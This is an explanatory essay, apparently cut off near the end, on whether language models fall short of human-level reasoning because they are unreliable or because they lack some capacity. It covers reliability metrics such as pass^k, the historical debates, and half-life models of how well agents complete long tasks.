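# Robustness or a Missing Ingredient: What Separates Language Models from Human-Level Reasoning

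## What is the disagreement about?

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions, reason and act. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. LLMs pass licensing exams in law and medicine and write working software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, but they struggle with things that look easier, such as counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a basic error during a long task. Researchers call this profile "jagged" and disagree about its cause. Some think the models already have the ingredients of human thought and fall short mainly because they are unreliable. Others think they lack something fundamental, perhaps original thought, learning from experience or a real model of the problem at hand.

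The answer affects forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, because progress in making an existing ability reliable is easier to predict than a discovery. It also affects which research would get us there. More training and better error-checking would do so if models lack only robustness, but a missing ingredient would require a new way of learning or a new kind of network.

### How developers build a language model

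A neural network is a web of simple arithmetic units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, determine what the network computes. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed it enormous quantities of text. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually follows more probable. The network acquires whatever grammar and arithmetic it has because they improve its predictions, and nobody writes the rules of either into it.

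Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and is a poor assistant, so developers add post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on sample requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the kinds of output that people prefer. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) describes pretraining and these two additions as the standard recipe at the start of 2025.

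Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) became another major stage of training that year. The model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code with unit tests. Training rewards the attempts that pass, which makes similar attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe, had introduced the technique under that name as a modest final step, using about ten thousand prompts according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training. The large laboratories then scaled it up. Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, observes that models trained this way learn to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth between strategies. He attributes most of the capability progress of 2025 to longer RLVR runs on models of roughly unchanged size.

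Models that write out such intermediate working before they answer are called reasoning models. An agent is a model plus software, called scaffolding, that lets it use tools such as a web browser, a memory file or a computer interface. The model picks an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the job ends.

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but it can still pick up a task from the text it is given, which is called in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented GPT-3, tested this by putting worked examples, typically 10 to 100, into the prompt without changing the weights. Larger models benefited more from the examples. The benefit is lost once the text is gone, so in-context learning differs from continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after deployment.

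Chance also affects the answers, because the network outputs probabilities and the software usually draws the next word from them at random. The same request can therefore produce a right answer once and a wrong one later.

### Capability, reliability and robustness

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time under good conditions. Reliability is how often it succeeds when it repeats a task it is capable of. Robustness is reliability that persists when the wording, setting or length of the task changes, or under adversarial pressure.

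Papers differ in how they define robustness, capability and reliability. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, uses "robustness" for consistency across repeated runs of one task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures capability as the average success rate on a single run, which mixes how much a system can do with how often it does it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering and divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how much damage its failures do). It treats all four as independent of capability. Its score for consistency of outcomes is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, so a system that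 always fails scores a perfect 1, while one that succeeds in 70% of runs on every task scores 0.16.

Much of the dispute turns on two other measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for a test in which an agent deals with a simulated customer of a shop or an airline. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 70% of the time and each attempt is independent of the others. Over eight attempts:

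- pass@8 = 1 − 0.3⁸, which is above 99.99%
- pass^8 = 0.7⁸, which is about 6%

The same model can score very well or very poorly, depending on whether the test counts its best attempt or its reliability across attempts. The right measure depends on the use. A programmer with good unit tests can let the model try eight times and keep a version that passes, but an airline using it to rebook passengers needs it to get each booking right the first time.

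In practice nobody knows the 70% beforehand. Testers run a task n times, count c successes, and calculate the chance that k runs picked from those n would all be successes. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), and the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). With seven successes in ten runs and k = 2, the estimates are 21/45, or 47%, for pass^2 and 42/45, or 93%, for pass@2. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the runs must be interchangeable, which they are not if, for example, one attempt alters a database that the next one uses.

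The simple formulas assume that attempts are independent, which is their weak point. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) analyzes attempts that share a hidden state ξ, which sets the chance of success, p(ξ). Pass^k is then the average of p(ξ)^k, which is at least the overall success rate raised to the power k and may be much higher. For example, two models could both average 70% over a set of tasks. If one has a 70% chance on every task, it scores almost 100% on pass@8 and 6% on pass^8. If the other always solves seven tasks in ten and never solves the remaining three, it scores 70% on both. The average doesn't distinguish a model that sometimes slips from one that cannot do certain things, which is roughly the distinction the two camps are arguing about.

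Real systems look like mixtures. In the shop half of the test by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts but solved only about 25% of tasks in all eight attempts. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%, so the agent must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others much less often. Newer models show the same unevenness. On *DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026), a set of multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash got 54% of one group of tasks right at least once in three attempts but only 31% right all three times. In another group it got nothing right in any attempt. On the tasks labelled "stop", GPT-6-astra got the same share right at least once as it did all three times, so it got each task right either every time or never. With only three attempts per task, a model that fails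 every time might still have a small chance of success.

### The two views

According to the robustness view, current LLMs can already perform every kind of operation that human reasoning needs, at least some of the time. They fall short of human-level thought mainly because they don't do so reliably enough across different wordings, settings and task lengths. According to the missing-ingredient view, human reasoning needs at least one capacity that current models lack, and making them more reliable at what they already do will not supply it. The robustness view has the heavier burden of proof because it covers every kind of operation, so a single exception would refute it.

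Each view has a strong and a weak form.

| View | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Existing methods will do, given more training and computing power | Existing methods will do with a small addition, such as a better memory or a better way of catching errors |
| Missing ingredient | The flaw belongs to LLMs as such, and no training will remove it | The flaw belongs to current training, and the same kind of network could gain the capacity in another way |

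The weak forms of the two views are nearly the same, but the strong forms predict different futures. If someone attached a new memory system to an LLM and the combination began to learn on the job, one side would call the memory system a small addition and the other would call it the missing ingredient. The disagreement between the weak forms is therefore partly about words.

*General Reasoning in LLMs*, the overview of a series of posts on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety researchers), states the robustness view plainly: if LLMs can do something unreliably now, they will likely do it reliably later. Its author sees no fundamental limit in the architecture and gives an 80% chance that LLMs will come to match most people at most cognitive tasks, provided that nothing interrupts progress, such as a shortage of data or chips. *Current Limitations of LLMs* (July 2026) ranks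 unreliability as the biggest obstacle, but also as the one where improvement is clearest.

On the other side, Sotala (2025), in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, asked several models of the time for the shortest solution to a nine-square sliding puzzle. Claude Sonnet 3.7 produced moves in which pieces vanished and reappeared elsewhere. Other models broke the rules by sliding pieces diagonally. GPT-4.5 said the minimum was 30 moves, but an online solver needed only 15. Sotala then asked Claude how to solve such a puzzle in general. It described a suitable algorithm and, once given the actual board, wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution.

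A defender of the robustness view would say that the models had the ability but failed to show it. Sotala draws the opposite conclusion, because all their other training had not been enough for a task a schoolchild could do. To him, this suggests that the models would also fail at real novelty. He expected the laboratories to fix these particular failures and said that a later model's success on them would not change his mind at all, since anyone can train a model on a known puzzle. His reasoning is fair, but it can be tested only with tasks that nobody has trained models to do.

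Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, goes further, listing hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability as basic research problems on which LLMs have made no progress. For reliability, that claim is hard to reconcile with the improvement recorded since. But if reliability does require basic research, the robustness view could be right about what is wrong with the models and too hopeful about how easily it can be fixed.

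### Where the idea of ingredients comes from

The suspicion that neural networks lack a piece of human thought is older than language models. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn used it to argue against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind by means of networks, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They observed that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and they called this property systematicity. Someone who had only memorised an enormous English phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, because each entry stands alone. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts must consist of reusable parts in a definite structure, as sentences do, and argued that a network without such structure does not explain systematicity. If a network does have that structure, then, as *Systematicity redux* sums up the dilemma, it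 merely implements the older theory and is no alternative to it.

Today's LLMs handle both sentences about John, so the example no longer separates people from machines. The worry about the phrase book remains, but the question is now whether a model recombines parts freely or relies on so many stored examples that the gaps rarely show.

The same paper also contains the reasoning that defenders of LLMs now rely on. People get lost in sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", and connectionists took this as evidence against an unlimited command of grammar. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that performance depends on both competence and limited resources. Speakers do better with more time, or with pencil and paper, so their difficulty comes from limits on memory and attention. The robustness view explains the failures of LLMs in the same way, as limits on performance rather than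 a lack of competence.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2017) lists the ingredients most relevant here. Children show two of them very early. Intuitive physics is the expectation that objects persist, are solid and hold together, and intuitive psychology is the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. Other ingredients concern learning. People build causal models, which explain what they see and let them imagine what would have happened otherwise. They build new ideas out of old parts, and they learn to learn, so that past tasks make the next one quicker to learn. Lake and colleagues added that people use these rich models very fast, within a fraction of a second when they take in a new scene.

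The list reflects a contrast between two pictures of intelligence, one that puts prediction from patterns first and one that puts building models of the world first. Lake and colleagues thought that engineers might build the ingredients into networks, or that future networks might learn them from related tasks. This is the weak form of the missing-ingredient view, and it leaves each item on the list open to test. In-context learning, which GPT-3 made famous four years after their preprint, is at least a candidate for learning to learn.

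### How the question looked before reasoning models

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, the June 2024 post that opened the Alignment Forum series, defines general reasoning as careful, step-by-step thought that also works in novel situations. The post asks whether LLMs are really limited in this kind of reasoning, if so whether larger models will overcome the limitation, and if not whether scaffolding and tools can make up for it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, found it plausible that AI would do the work of a remote employee by 2027. François Chollet, at the opposite end of the debate, held that LLMs match new problems to the vast number they have seen and cannot solve truly novel ones.

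Three kinds of test then seemed to favour Chollet. Models did badly at planning trips and meetings, at the visual puzzles of his ARC benchmark, and at "blocksworld", a classic exercise in rearranging stacks of coloured blocks. When experimenters disguised the blocks problem with unfamiliar words, the models' success rate fell almost to zero. But a reader found that the scheduling problems were full of errors, and according to the post itself, some disguised versions of the blocks problem would baffle a human too.

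The opposing explanation, from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, was that errors compound over many steps. A model that errs on 5% of steps will get through 15 steps only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵), even if it is capable of every step. The same idea underlies the time horizon, a now common measure of the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs.

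Four months later, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) reported results for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Success on ordinary blocksworld rose from a previous best of 57.6% to 97.8%. On the disguised version, which had looked impossible for LLMs, it rose from at most 4.3% to 52.8%. The comparison is not quite equal, because o1-preview used far more computing power on each answer. OpenAI had changed the training, which was not among the options in the June questions, rather than simply enlarging the model or adding tools. The robustness camp can count this change as a small addition, and the other camp as a missing ingredient.

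## Why do some researchers think the ingredients are already there?

The case for the robustness view rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. LLMs show competence in nearly every kind of reasoning that people do.
2. Human thought is itself largely association and the reuse of learned patterns, so a machine that works this way need not lack anything essential.
3. Most of an LLM's failures occur on tasks that the same model sometimes gets right.
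4. What LLMs lack is therefore dependability.

The claim about failures matters most to the argument because, unlike the other two premises, it explains why the models go wrong. Anyone can test it by running the same task many times. The other two premises could be true and an ingredient could still be missing. A model could be competent at nearly every kind of reasoning and still lack one that matters, and even if most human thought is association, the rest might be what produces a new theory.

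However, "sometimes gets right" has to mean more often than chance, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Even if most failures fit this description, a missing ingredient could explain the rest.

Some results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, fit the premise. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, the model can work alone for 12 hours if it has to succeed only half the time, but for only 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. On tasks between those lengths, it succeeds between 50% and 80% of the time. These are averages, so they don't show whether the model occasionally slips on tasks it can do or always fails certain tasks.

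Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are more striking. This benchmark, a successor to the visual puzzles that once supported Chollet's side, puts a model in an unfamiliar interactive environment where it must work out the goal without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that kept its earlier reasoning available from one step to the next. The weights were the same both times, so the lower score understated what the model could do. Whether the retained reasoning is a small addition or the missing ingredient again depends partly on how those terms are defined.

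Defenders of the view also need to show that failing a task doesn't prove a model lacks the ability. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises two papers on this point. Shojaee and colleagues concluded from failures on enlarged logic puzzles that reasoning models do not think, and Ullman concluded from failures on altered tests of theory of mind (the grasp of what other people believe) that LLMs have none. Both inferences work only if a mind has a capacity fully or not at all, but people have such capacities to different degrees. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) makes a related point against the philosophers Stoljar and Zhang, who argue that LLMs do not think because thinkers are by and large rational. A maths teacher who finds a mistaken inference in a student's homework still recognises that the student made an inference. These arguments answer an objection, but evidence that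 LLMs have the ability can come only from their successes.

### Intelligence as association

In March 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Trenton Bricken of Anthropic and Sholto Douglas, who then worked on Google's Gemini models, for an episode titled *How LLMs actually think*. Bricken, who trained in neuroscience, argued that most intelligence, in humans too, is pattern matching, and that a hierarchy of associative memories can do a great deal of it.

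An associative memory returns a stored item when it receives a cue. If the cue is a blurred version of the item, such as a friend's face seen through rain, the memory returns the clear version. A cue can also retrieve a different item, as A leads to B and B to C in the alphabet, so a chain of look-ups can end far from the first cue. Simple associations between objects support more abstract ones. For example, a wedding ring brings to mind a set of ideas about marriage.

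Bricken's evidence came partly from the brain. In the 1980s, Pentti Kanerva devised an algorithm for associative memory and later noticed that its circuit diagram looked like the core circuit of the cerebellum, a part of the brain best known for fine motor control. Bricken's own research found that the algorithm also closely resembles attention, the operation an LLM uses to retrieve relevant information from earlier text. He found it striking that evolution, Kanerva and the designers of LLMs had arrived at much the same mechanism. But fruit flies have the same circuit, as he pointed out, so it cannot be what sets human reasoning apart. The resemblance shows at most that brains and LLMs share a useful component.

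Patel objected that Sherlock Holmes does more than associate, because he deduces the culprit from a tattoo and a mark on the wall. Bricken answered that deduction is association at a higher level, helped by a long working memory. An LLM processes text in a stack of layers. The first layer can look up only individual words, but look-ups in later layers start from a mixture of what earlier ones found, so a theory of the crime can build up layer by layer. Douglas agreed, but nobody in the conversation had tested whether deduction arises from association in this way.

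Bricken also argued that a machine with a fixed number of layers may be enough to handle sentences nested within sentences, because people manage only five to seven levels in practice. Fodor and Pylyshyn had attributed this limit to memory and held that the underlying grammatical competence is unlimited. That competence doesn't matter for Bricken's purpose, because a machine only has to match what people actually do.

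A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a philosophy blog post, gives a weaker version of the premise. The commenter believes that LLMs only interpolate, meaning that they fill in the space between examples they have seen, but adds that most human work, including science, is interpolation too. Another commenter replies that the distinction is hard to apply, because text can vary along so many dimensions that almost any new input lies outside the region the examples enclose, and nobody can say exactly what the training data covers. That makes interpolation a poor test for either side, whether or not recombining old ideas can be creative.

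### Nines of reliability

Patel suggested in the same interview that AI agents had not taken off because the models could not stay with a task for long. Douglas instead blamed "nines of reliability", meaning compounding errors. Engineers count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine and 99% is two. Douglas said that going from 90% to 99% on single tasks would largely remove the problem. He thought the next increase in model size might add the extra nine, and he complained that academic tests, which mostly set one problem at a time, hardly measured this.

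Bricken connected the point to research led by Rylan Schaeffer on why abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if five words in a row are right, and the model gets each word right with probability p, independently of the others. Its score is p⁵:

- at p = 0.5, the score is 3%
- at p = 0.9, it is 59%
- at p = 0.99, it is 95%

The model improves steadily, but someone who sees only the scores might think it gained a new ability partway through. Bricken concluded that the ability was more or less there to begin with. Patel mentioned that a better way to see this steady improvement is to record how a model's success rate on a coding problem climbs from one attempt in a thousand to one in a hundred and then one in ten.

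This supports the robustness view for kinds of reasoning where the chance of success starts above zero, but it gives no reason to think the chance starts above zero for every kind.

### Bricken and Douglas part ways

By May 2025 both men worked at Anthropic, and Patel asked them, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, whether they still blamed the missing nines. Douglas said that, in retrospect, this was probably not what limited the models. They could solve very difficult intellectual problems when the problems were well defined and the relevant material was in front of them. They struggled when they lacked context, when a change touched many files, or when the job was vague and required exploring and trying things out. As a rule of thumb, they did well where developers could give them a good feedback loop, such as tests that code must pass, and badly elsewhere.

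The revision matters because it changes what kind of failure to expect. A model that never receives the information it needs will fail no matter how often it is run. Brian Leiter, the law professor who runs the blog, gives an example in the comments. He writes that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges because they learn from published opinions, which leave out judges' political and practical reasons. A reader replied that this was ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. If so, better data might fix the problem, but more reliability or a new kind of network would not.

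Douglas's position in 2025, however, was closest to the weak form of the robustness view, with feedback and context added, rather than to the missing-ingredient view. He thought that reinforcement learning had already produced expert performance in competitive programming and mathematics, and that nothing in the method prevents it from teaching a network new things (whether it has done so in LLMs is a separate dispute).

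Bricken still held that models can do much more than the average user assumes, given good prompts and scaffolding. He said the complaint that they cannot be creative or do new science seemed to be a "skill issue", slang for a failing in the user. His main example was a drug candidate from FutureHouse, a research organisation. As he understood it, a model had read a large amount of medical literature, made new connections and proposed experiments, which people then carried out. He also knew of two people who had produced whole books with LLMs, and he described a long prompt that made ChatGPT very good at working out where a photograph was taken. It included an instruction to form five hypotheses and give each a probability.

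These are anecdotes, and Bricken admitted that he had not compared the photograph prompt with a simpler one. Also, if a user has to tell the model to consider five hypotheses, the model may be able to weigh hypotheses, but it was the user who judged that the problem called for it.

Douglas predicted in the interview that within about a year agents would do close to a day's work for a junior engineer. GPT-6 Astra has since exceeded that, with a time horizon of 12 hours at a 50% success rate, so the scope of the work agents can do has grown. But its time horizon falls to 70 minutes at an 80% success rate, so agents still lack the nines of reliability that Bricken was waiting for.

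### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

Other researchers have defended the premise about broad competence, often in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but usually means AI that can do most of what a human mind can. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper reports a long series of trials with an early version of GPT-4 in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields. They thought one could reasonably see the model as an early, incomplete AGI. But they also suggested that going further might require something beyond next-word prediction, so they held the robustness view with reservations.

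Later that year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the LLMs of the time to ENIAC, a 1945 computer. ENIAC was slow and often broke down, but it could follow sequences, loops and conditions, which made it general-purpose, unlike its predecessors. Later computers improved on its speed, memory and reliability. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought AI had already achieved the key property, generality, and expected it to improve in the same way.

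The comparison captures the robustness view well, but it assumes that universality applies to minds as it does to computers, which may not be true. Alan Turing had defined exactly what it means for a computing machine to be universal, so engineers could know that a better ENIAC would need no new kind of operation. There is no such definition for thought. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026), the philosopher Kenny Easwaran similarly says it is not at all clear that Turing would have extended the idea of universality from computation to intelligence.

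*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 commentary in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, is the fullest recent statement of the case that it does. The four researchers come from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. They define general intelligence as competence in many fields (breadth) and doing well in them (depth), with humans setting the standard for how much of each is enough. A system can meet this definition without being perfect, mastering everything, working like a human brain or surpassing people.

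Their method is inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. We cannot look inside other people's heads to check that they understand, so we infer it from what they say and do. Chen and colleagues apply the same standard to machines, with evidence in three tiers that Erika Johnson sets out in an article for their university:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
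- **Expert level:** gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any human makes.

Chen and colleagues held in February 2026 that the best LLMs had reached the first two tiers, and that asking for the third would disqualify nearly everyone. They also answered ten objections. The main ones, as Daily Nous and ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까* report them, are these:

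| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
| LLMs only parrot their training data | They solve new, unpublished mathematics problems, and training on code improves their reasoning in other fields |
| They have no model of the world | Having one only means being able to say what would happen if things were different, and LLMs know that a glass dropped on tiles breaks and a pillow does not |
| They have no body | People would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to them only by radio |
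| They have no goals of their own | An oracle that speaks only when someone asks it a question can still be intelligent |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to reach a level plays as well as one who took a single year |
| They hallucinate, stating falsehoods as fact | People have false memories and assert them confidently |

The answer about parroting is the strongest, because a model cannot solve an unpublished problem from memory alone. Some of the other answers don't address what the critics are concerned about. The chess master who learned slowly plays as well as one who learned quickly, but would be at a disadvantage in a job that required learning a new game every year. Learning on the job is one of the candidates for a missing ingredient. The philosopher Will Conner points out at Daily Nous that the embodiment objection is more about adapting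 to feedback from one's surroundings than about having a body. Another reader there accepts that people misremember, but adds that a human professor can usually say which of their answers are shaky.

Chen and colleagues differ from the robustness view in thinking that the models are already at the human level, since unreliable people also count as intelligent. They attribute the demand for perfect reliability to companies that need to make money. Their commentary therefore supports the premise about competence but does little to explain why the models fail. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here* welcomes the argument but adds the word "jagged" to its conclusion. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, objects to the question itself, because human-level intelligence is a mix of abilities and the answer may be yes in one sense and no in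 another. This is a serious problem for the dispute over ingredients, since an overall verdict can hide the absence of any one ability.

In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of researchers thought that enlarging current systems was unlikely to produce human-level AI, according to ZDNet Korea. Industry opinion has since moved the other way. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, and he expected its abilities to remain uneven. In September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, he said he personally thought AGI had been reached. As AGI Society notes, he gave no definition or test, and his company sells the model.

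### Replies to the *Nature* commentary

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), the long version of a reply in *Nature*, accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the definition of AGI. They argue that the people who introduced the term meant competence that is robust and flexible in new situations, and that current systems are brittle and sensitive to how a user words a request. Chen and colleagues could reply that humans can be brittle too. But even if the critics are right about the definition, their complaint doesn't favour the missing-ingredient view over the robustness view, whose supporters would agree that the models are brittle and that this keeps them short of the goal.

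The other charge, that the commentary rests on behaviour alone, is harder to answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including photographs they had never seen. Nobody infers from this that pigeons can reason abstractly. The researchers also describe a study in which LLMs and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed even though they judged the sources differently. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgement, whereas LLMs tended to give a confident verdict.

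That study is good evidence that matching outputs can hide a difference, but the difference also appeared in behaviour when the researchers looked at harder cases. Wider testing is therefore a partial remedy. The reply's claim that LLMs struggle with long tasks is also out of date, given what GPT-6 Astra can now do.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin takes the objection further in the comments at Daily Nous, arguing that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible message, could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Chen and colleagues can answer that no such table could exist. For messages of 100 words, with only ten sensible choices for each word, it would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A network that fits in a data centre therefore has to work out most of its answers. Maudlin replies that the table's size doesn't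 matter, because the example shows that intelligence can't be defined by behaviour. He is right about that, but an inference to the best explanation doesn't need such a definition. It needs only the best available account of the systems that exist, and those systems can't be look-up tables of this kind.

Maudlin's other argument is stronger. Shoppers can recognise real fruit at a glance, but they should stop trusting a glance once they learn that many people have worked hard to make convincing imitations. Similarly, because engineers built LLMs to produce human-sounding text, such text is weaker evidence of a mind. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls it circular to build a system to pass a test and then cite the result as evidence. This argument undermines the first tier of evidence, where sounding human is the whole task. It has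 much less force against a correct solution to a new problem, which a system cannot fake by sounding right. Salvaggio grants that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that only the human mind is a black box. We have no rival to intelligence as an explanation of what a person says, but we do have one for LLMs, because we know they are the product of statistical optimisation for predicting the next piece of text. He argues that to infer anything more, we would need evidence that this mechanism cannot fully explain their behaviour. In a longer version in Italian, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, he adds that the difficulty of tracing a particular answer through the network means the network is complex, but not mysterious.

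Vannacci is right that we know far more about the origin of an LLM than about the origin of a thought. But next-word prediction describes what the training rewarded, and many different internal procedures could earn that reward, from crude memorisation to something like working through the problem. The two camps disagree about which of these a network learned. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the commentary, says in Johnson's article that the builders of these systems do not understand why they succeeded. Vannacci also proposes a standard of proof that people could not meet. A complete neuroscience would explain everything a person says by the activity of their neurons, but that would not show that the person understood nothing.

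## How far does unreliability alone limit long tasks?

If LLMs lack only reliability, compounding mistakes should explain their failures on long tasks. Error-checking should also help them a great deal, since it can catch mistakes but can't supply a missing ability.

### How errors compound

Douglas and Bricken's calculation applies to any number of steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task, the agent completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. For a 100-step task, that probability is 37% at p = 0.99 and 90% at p = 0.999.

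*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s, which is ln(s) / ln(p) steps. For a 50% success rate, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. Cutting errors to a tenth makes feasible tasks ten times longer, but a test that scores single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point. Someone who looks only at short tests could therefore think progress is slowing while the length of feasible tasks is growing fast.

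Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Meta, drew a much gloomier conclusion from the same formula. At a debate at New York University in March 2023, he showed a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". "Autoregressive" means generating text word by word. If every word has some chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n words stays on course is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. On this argument, the flaw lies in how LLMs generate text, so it would affect all of them.

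As Sinha and colleagues point out, the calculation assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. The second assumption is false for current models, which often notice a mistake and go back. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, read a sample of failed runs for its original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed.

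An agent that repairs its own errors is much more likely to finish a long task. If it errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of those errors before they do damage, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Some errors still get through, so the chance of success still falls exponentially with task length, but much more slowly. LeCun's formula is correct for a given error rate, but it is no reason to think that the error rate can't keep falling.

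### The half-life model

It is hard to say what counts as a step in most real work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) avoids the problem by measuring a task's length as the time it takes a human, as METR does. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their times as the task lengths. It then runs each agent several times on each task and fits a curve to the agent's success rate at different lengths. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

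Ord's hypothesis is that an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a human would need. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, and the 50% time horizon is then the agent's half-life, h. Its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), so the longest task it can complete at success rate q is h × log₂(1/q). For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours:

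| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 0.014 | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 52 seconds |

The hypothesis also explains why an agent that can do a day's work often fails at two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

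In METR's first measurements, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. Ord calculated that, on that trend, agents would reach 80% reliability at a given task length about a year after they reached 50%, and 99% about four years after they reached 50%. Every further nine of reliability would take two more years. Progress has since been faster. In its January announcement of an enlarged set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, which would shorten the time for each further nine to about 14 months.

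Karpathy had come to a similar view through his work on self-driving cars at Tesla. In an interview with Patel in October 2025, he described a "march of nines", in which a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. If he is right, an impressive demonstration is weak evidence of when a product will be dependable. His account still fits the robustness view, since adding nines requires a lot of work but no new kind of ability.

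### How well the half-life model fits

At first, the half-life model seemed to fit the data well. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in its original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, while the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. Ord judged that his curve fitted the data for six agents about as well as METR's did, although his had one adjustable parameter to METR's two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

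Later models fit less well. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its public page in May 2026, and *Current Limitations of LLMs* gives the model's time horizons as about 17 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80%. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from Huxiu's reporting.

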